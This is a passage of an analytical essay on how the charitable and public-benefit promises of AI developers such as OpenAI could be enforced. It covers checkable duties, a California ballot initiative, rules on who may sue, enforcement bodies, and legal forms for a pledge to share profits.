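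### Duties a court can check

Lawyers can get around part of this problem by adding duties whose breach is easy to see. For example, OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of a change of control. In *Oberly*, the Kirby Foundation's charter required three members, and a judge could count the members and find only one.

A Californian ballot initiative went much further in this direction. Its sponsor was Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that she filed it with a campaign group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and that an early version would have let a new state board reverse conversions dating back to the start of 2024. The amended text, which Ramarao (2026), in *California Charitable Assets Protection Act*, submitted that January, contained a long list of checkable duties for research charities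 that had restructured:

- At least three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors had to be independent of the company, and at most one could also sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit had to give 60 days' notice before appointing a director or amending its charter, and the company had to give 90 days' notice of a change of control.
- Any change to an agreement with the attorney general needed the consent of the attorney general, the new board and a judge.

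OpenAI would have failed the first of these, because nine of its nonprofit's eleven directors sit on both boards, and showing this would not have required any argument about what benefits humanity. The last would have closed a serious gap in OpenAI's memorandum with California, which is that the two parties can end the memorandum by signing a document.

Checkable duties have limits too. A company can give proper notice of a bad decision, or appoint directors who meet every test of independence but never disagree with its managers. A measurable promise also needs someone who can enforce it. Not for Private Gain notes that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to the team responsible for AGI's safety but broke the promise. An auditor could have measured the shortfall, but OpenAI had made the promise in public rather than in its charter, and no court enforced it.

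Ramarao's initiative also tried to make the wide purpose checkable. Anyone could have proposed a standard to the board for what OpenAI's mission required in practice. The board would have chosen among the proposals based on faithfulness to the mission, measurability and several other qualities, and OpenAI's own proposal would have won a tie. Adopting a standard would have required five of the seven votes. OpenAI could have objected that a standard was unfeasible, but not merely because it would reduce profits.

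This has an advantage over leaving the question to a trial, because specialists would set the standard in advance and could revise it, and a judge would only have to compare OpenAI's conduct with it. But the board's instructions were hardly narrower than the mission. They defined "safety and security" under ten headings, from environmental sustainability to national security, and the last covered anything else needed to benefit humanity or the public. The board would have had almost as much freedom as OpenAI's directors have now, but without the directors' financial conflicts. Its seven members would also have been deciding what the whole world needed, though California's elected officials would have chosen all of them.

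### Letting more people sue

American courts already let some outsiders enforce a charity's duties if they have a special interest. In 1993 Mary Grace Blasko, Curt Crossley and David Lloyd surveyed the cases and found five factors that influenced judges:

1. how extraordinary the disputed act and the requested remedy are
2. whether the charity acted in bad faith
3. whether the attorney general is available and effective
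4. who benefits from the charity, and how they are connected to it
5. whether it is socially desirable to let this person sue

The factors leave judges considerable discretion. In 2005 Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court applied them and voted four to three to let the Milton Hershey School's alumni sue. The state Supreme Court reversed that decision in *In re Milton Hershey School* (FindLaw). It accepted that the alumni's concern was "real and commendable" but held that concern was not a legal interest. The court did not want graduates acting as a "shadow board".

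The New Hampshire Supreme Court adopted the five factors in 2019 but turned the applicant away. Mary Baker Eddy, who founded Christian Science, had left money in trust to repair her Boston church, the Mother Church, and promote the religion. The trustees were also directors of the Mother Church. A branch church in Melbourne, Australia, alleged that they had diverted some $26 million to the Mother Church, and wanted an independent trustee. The court held that the branch, one of about 1,400, did not belong to a small, well-defined class, because promoting a religion was so broad a purpose. It also found that the state's director of charitable trusts was now active, although his record over the years had been "mixed and arguably deficient".

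He had not answered the Melbourne branch church's complaints until a court scheduled a hearing on whether the church could sue. A lower court later ordered independent audits and a list of everyone who received money. The church thus seems to have improved enforcement of the trust without winning standing, which is good evidence for giving outsiders at least a right to be heard.

An AI safety group that sued OpenAI would do best on the first factor, provided it was trying to stop a fundamental change, because courts have been readier to hear challenges to a charity's closure than complaints about its daily management. The group would do badly on the fourth factor, since a class of 1,400 churches was too loose and humanity has about eight billion members. In 2017 the American Law Institute approved a stricter test, which requires an outsider to satisfy all of five similar factors. Anyone claiming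 to speak for humanity would be unlikely to qualify under that test.

Ramarao's initiative would have gone to the other extreme by letting any California resident sue, along with donors, employees, related organisations and anyone who would benefit if the charity kept its promises, which for OpenAI means everyone alive. A winner would have kept between 25% and 50% of any penalty. The maximum penalty for breaking an agreement with the attorney general was $5 million, so a successful claimant could have received up to $2.5 million plus legal costs.

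The usual objection is that competitors and fee-seeking lawyers would overwhelm the charity with lawsuits. The initiative required 60 days' notice and blocked a private suit if the attorney general was diligently pursuing the same violations. Those rules would have prevented duplicate suits, but not a new complaint from a competitor. A better rule would limit standing to organisations with an established record and no stake in a competitor, and would let them enforce only the checkable duties, without a share of the penalties. They would then have little to gain from harassment, and judges would not have to decide what is good for humanity.

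Someone would still have to decide which organisations qualify. England has allowed "any person interested" in a charity to sue since 1853, and Jing (2021), in *Enforcing charitable trusts*, finds that English courts still struggle to interpret the phrase.

### A funded enforcer, or a ban

Wider standing does little for a group that cannot pay lawyers or see the company's records. Not for Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general could appoint an independent body to oversee reforms at OpenAI. Ramarao's initiative would have created a permanent board with its own staff and the power to demand documents. The board could have charged a company up to $250,000 a year for a certificate of compliance, plus a yearly fee that rose with the value of the company's charitable assets.

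In *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), the California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the measure would probably cost the state between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly low hundreds of millions, mostly covered by fees and penalties. Cost is a weak objection, since even $50 million a year would be about 0.04% of the OpenAI nonprofit's $130 billion stake. The office also warned that the state or federal constitution might not allow every provision.

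Independence is a more serious concern, because a body funded by fees from a few companies may come to depend on them. The initiative barred former board members from working for those companies for three years. But the legislature would have had to release the money, so politicians friendly to OpenAI could have withheld the board's funding without abolishing it.

A bigger weakness was that the initiative applied only to companies with a charity in their past. Those developing advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding their technology, so OpenAI would have needed permission but most of its competitors would not. That would have discouraged founders from starting as a charity, and so from making a promise that an attorney general can enforce. Rules on dangerous models should apply to every developer, leaving a charity enforcer to look after the charity's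 property and control.

Ramarao's measure never went to a vote. She needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State, and on 14 August 2026 a state elections analyst announced that she had fallen short (Hackeling, 2026, *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets*). The California Legislative Analyst's Office also reviewed a rival measure, which would have created a commission to approve large AI companies' plans for benefiting the public. Alexander Oldham sponsored that measure, which was withdrawn in February 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

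In March 2025 California Assemblymember Diane Papan tried a simple ban by taking over AB 501, until then a minor bill about how many people must sign a nonprofit's founding articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), her version would have barred "startup venture capital nonprofits" with revenue of at least $100 million over any five years from becoming businesses or transferring more than $100 million of assets in a sale.

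A ban is easy for a court to apply, but it also blocks good deals. A similar law covering health insurers would have prevented the Blue Cross conversion, which produced about $3 billion for charity. OpenAI might also have argued, as Blue Cross first did, that the nonprofit itself was not converting.

Nobody had to test the point, because Papan replaced her text with rules on aircraft liens ten days after she filed it, without any announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). Legislators later rewrote the bill again. CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026) shows that it became law in September 2026 as a measure against false lawsuits and liens and contains nothing about charities.

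### Relators, other states and other countries

Some improvements would need much less legislation. When an attorney general refuses to let someone sue as a relator, a statute could require written reasons within, say, 60 days and let a judge review them. Attorneys general would object that their reasons might expose a confidential investigation, and that judges should not tell a small office how to use its lawyers. To meet these objections, the office could give sensitive reasons to the judge in private, and the judge could look only for legal mistakes, such as the attorney general's use of the wrong test in *Holt*. England already goes further by letting people ask a High Court judge for permission to sue if the Charity Commission refuses it. Musk would probably have lost such a review, since he had just tried to buy OpenAI, but an applicant without his conflicts would have had a chance.

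States could also act together. California and Delaware reached separate agreements with OpenAI, on different terms (Johnson 2026). A single agreement could require both states to sign any change, and the two offices could share experts and evidence. Adding more states would bring more lawyers but also more local demands. When Banner Health sold its nursing homes, two states each tried to keep the proceeds within its borders. A joint agreement could forbid any state to take jobs or grants for itself, though some states might then have no reason to join.

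Every state attorney general answers to Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. An international supervisor could represent the rest. The South West Africa cases suggest that its treaty should give every member an express right to sue, require majority decisions so that the developer's own government has no veto, and name a successor in case the supervisor is dissolved. But the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could decline to join or could ignore any rulings.

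A more modest version would not need a treaty. Delaware lets the deed of a purpose trust name its enforcer, so Anthropic and its stockholders could amend their deed to add a panel of people from several countries, with a budget and the right to see the trustees' records. The panel could sue in Delaware, where a judge can make orders that bind the company. Companies may not want to give outsiders that power, but a company that says it serves humanity would find it awkward to explain why only its investors should be able to enforce that commitment.

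### A pledge of a tenth of the profits

The choice of legal form also affects who can enforce a promise. Suppose an AI developer pledges a tenth of its yearly profits to humanity, pays for three years and then stops. It has just made $20 billion in profit, so it owes $2 billion.

| Form of the pledge | Who can sue for the money? | Who can act if they do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | Normally nobody |
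| Gift to a charity | The charity | The attorney general |
| Purpose trust | The trustee | The enforcer |
| PBC's charter | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Normally nobody |

Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, a developer would promise by contract to share its profits if they ever became enormous. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an online post by a law student, examines how English courts would treat a breach. If the developer sold its technology before the profits arrived, a judge might dismiss the lost windfall as "remote speculation" and award little. The court would not order the developer to keep its promise if the other party had given nothing in return, or if keeping it meant breaking a contract with an innocent buyer.

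The post adds that a purely self-interested developer on the verge of enormous profits would usually do better to break its promise, since it might never have to pay. Similar reasoning applies to the developer in the example, which has already made its profits. Let x be the probability that it loses in court and has to pay the $2 billion plus, say, $50 million in legal costs. Stopping payment is cheaper on average if:

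x × $2.05 billion < $2 billion, or x < 97.6%

This leaves out interest and the damage to the developer's reputation. The risk of losing would also be high, because a fixed sum already due is much simpler to claim than a windfall that never came. The larger problem is that the other party can settle for a small sum or forgive the debt, and humanity cannot object because it is not a party to the contract.

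If the developer makes the contract with a charity, the charity's directors cannot forgive $2 billion without breaching their duties. The attorney general can sue them if they try, but he may not find out or may decide not to act.

In a purpose trust, the trustees hold the developer's promise as trust property and have to collect the money promised. If they don't, the enforcer can take them to court. But if the developer chose both the trustees and the enforcer, they could all agree to excuse it from paying, as the friend and the trustee of the seed bank did.

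A clause in a PBC's charter is the weakest of the four, because the stockholders who can sue are better off when payment stops. An investor with 2% of the company who sued and won would bear $40 million of the cost. Obsolete's 2025 article *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that no Delaware PBC had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission.

The developer could strengthen the charity's position by giving it property at the start instead of a promise. The post on the Windfall Clause recommends a special class of shares, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to pay money. These shares could carry a right to a tenth of the profits. The terms would have to define profit carefully, or the developer could reduce it by raising its managers' pay. They would also need to set a fixed payment date and require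 an outside auditor. A judge could then find a breach by reading the accounts. The charity's purpose should name an activity, such as vaccinating children against malaria, and not just the good of humanity, so that the spending can be checked too.
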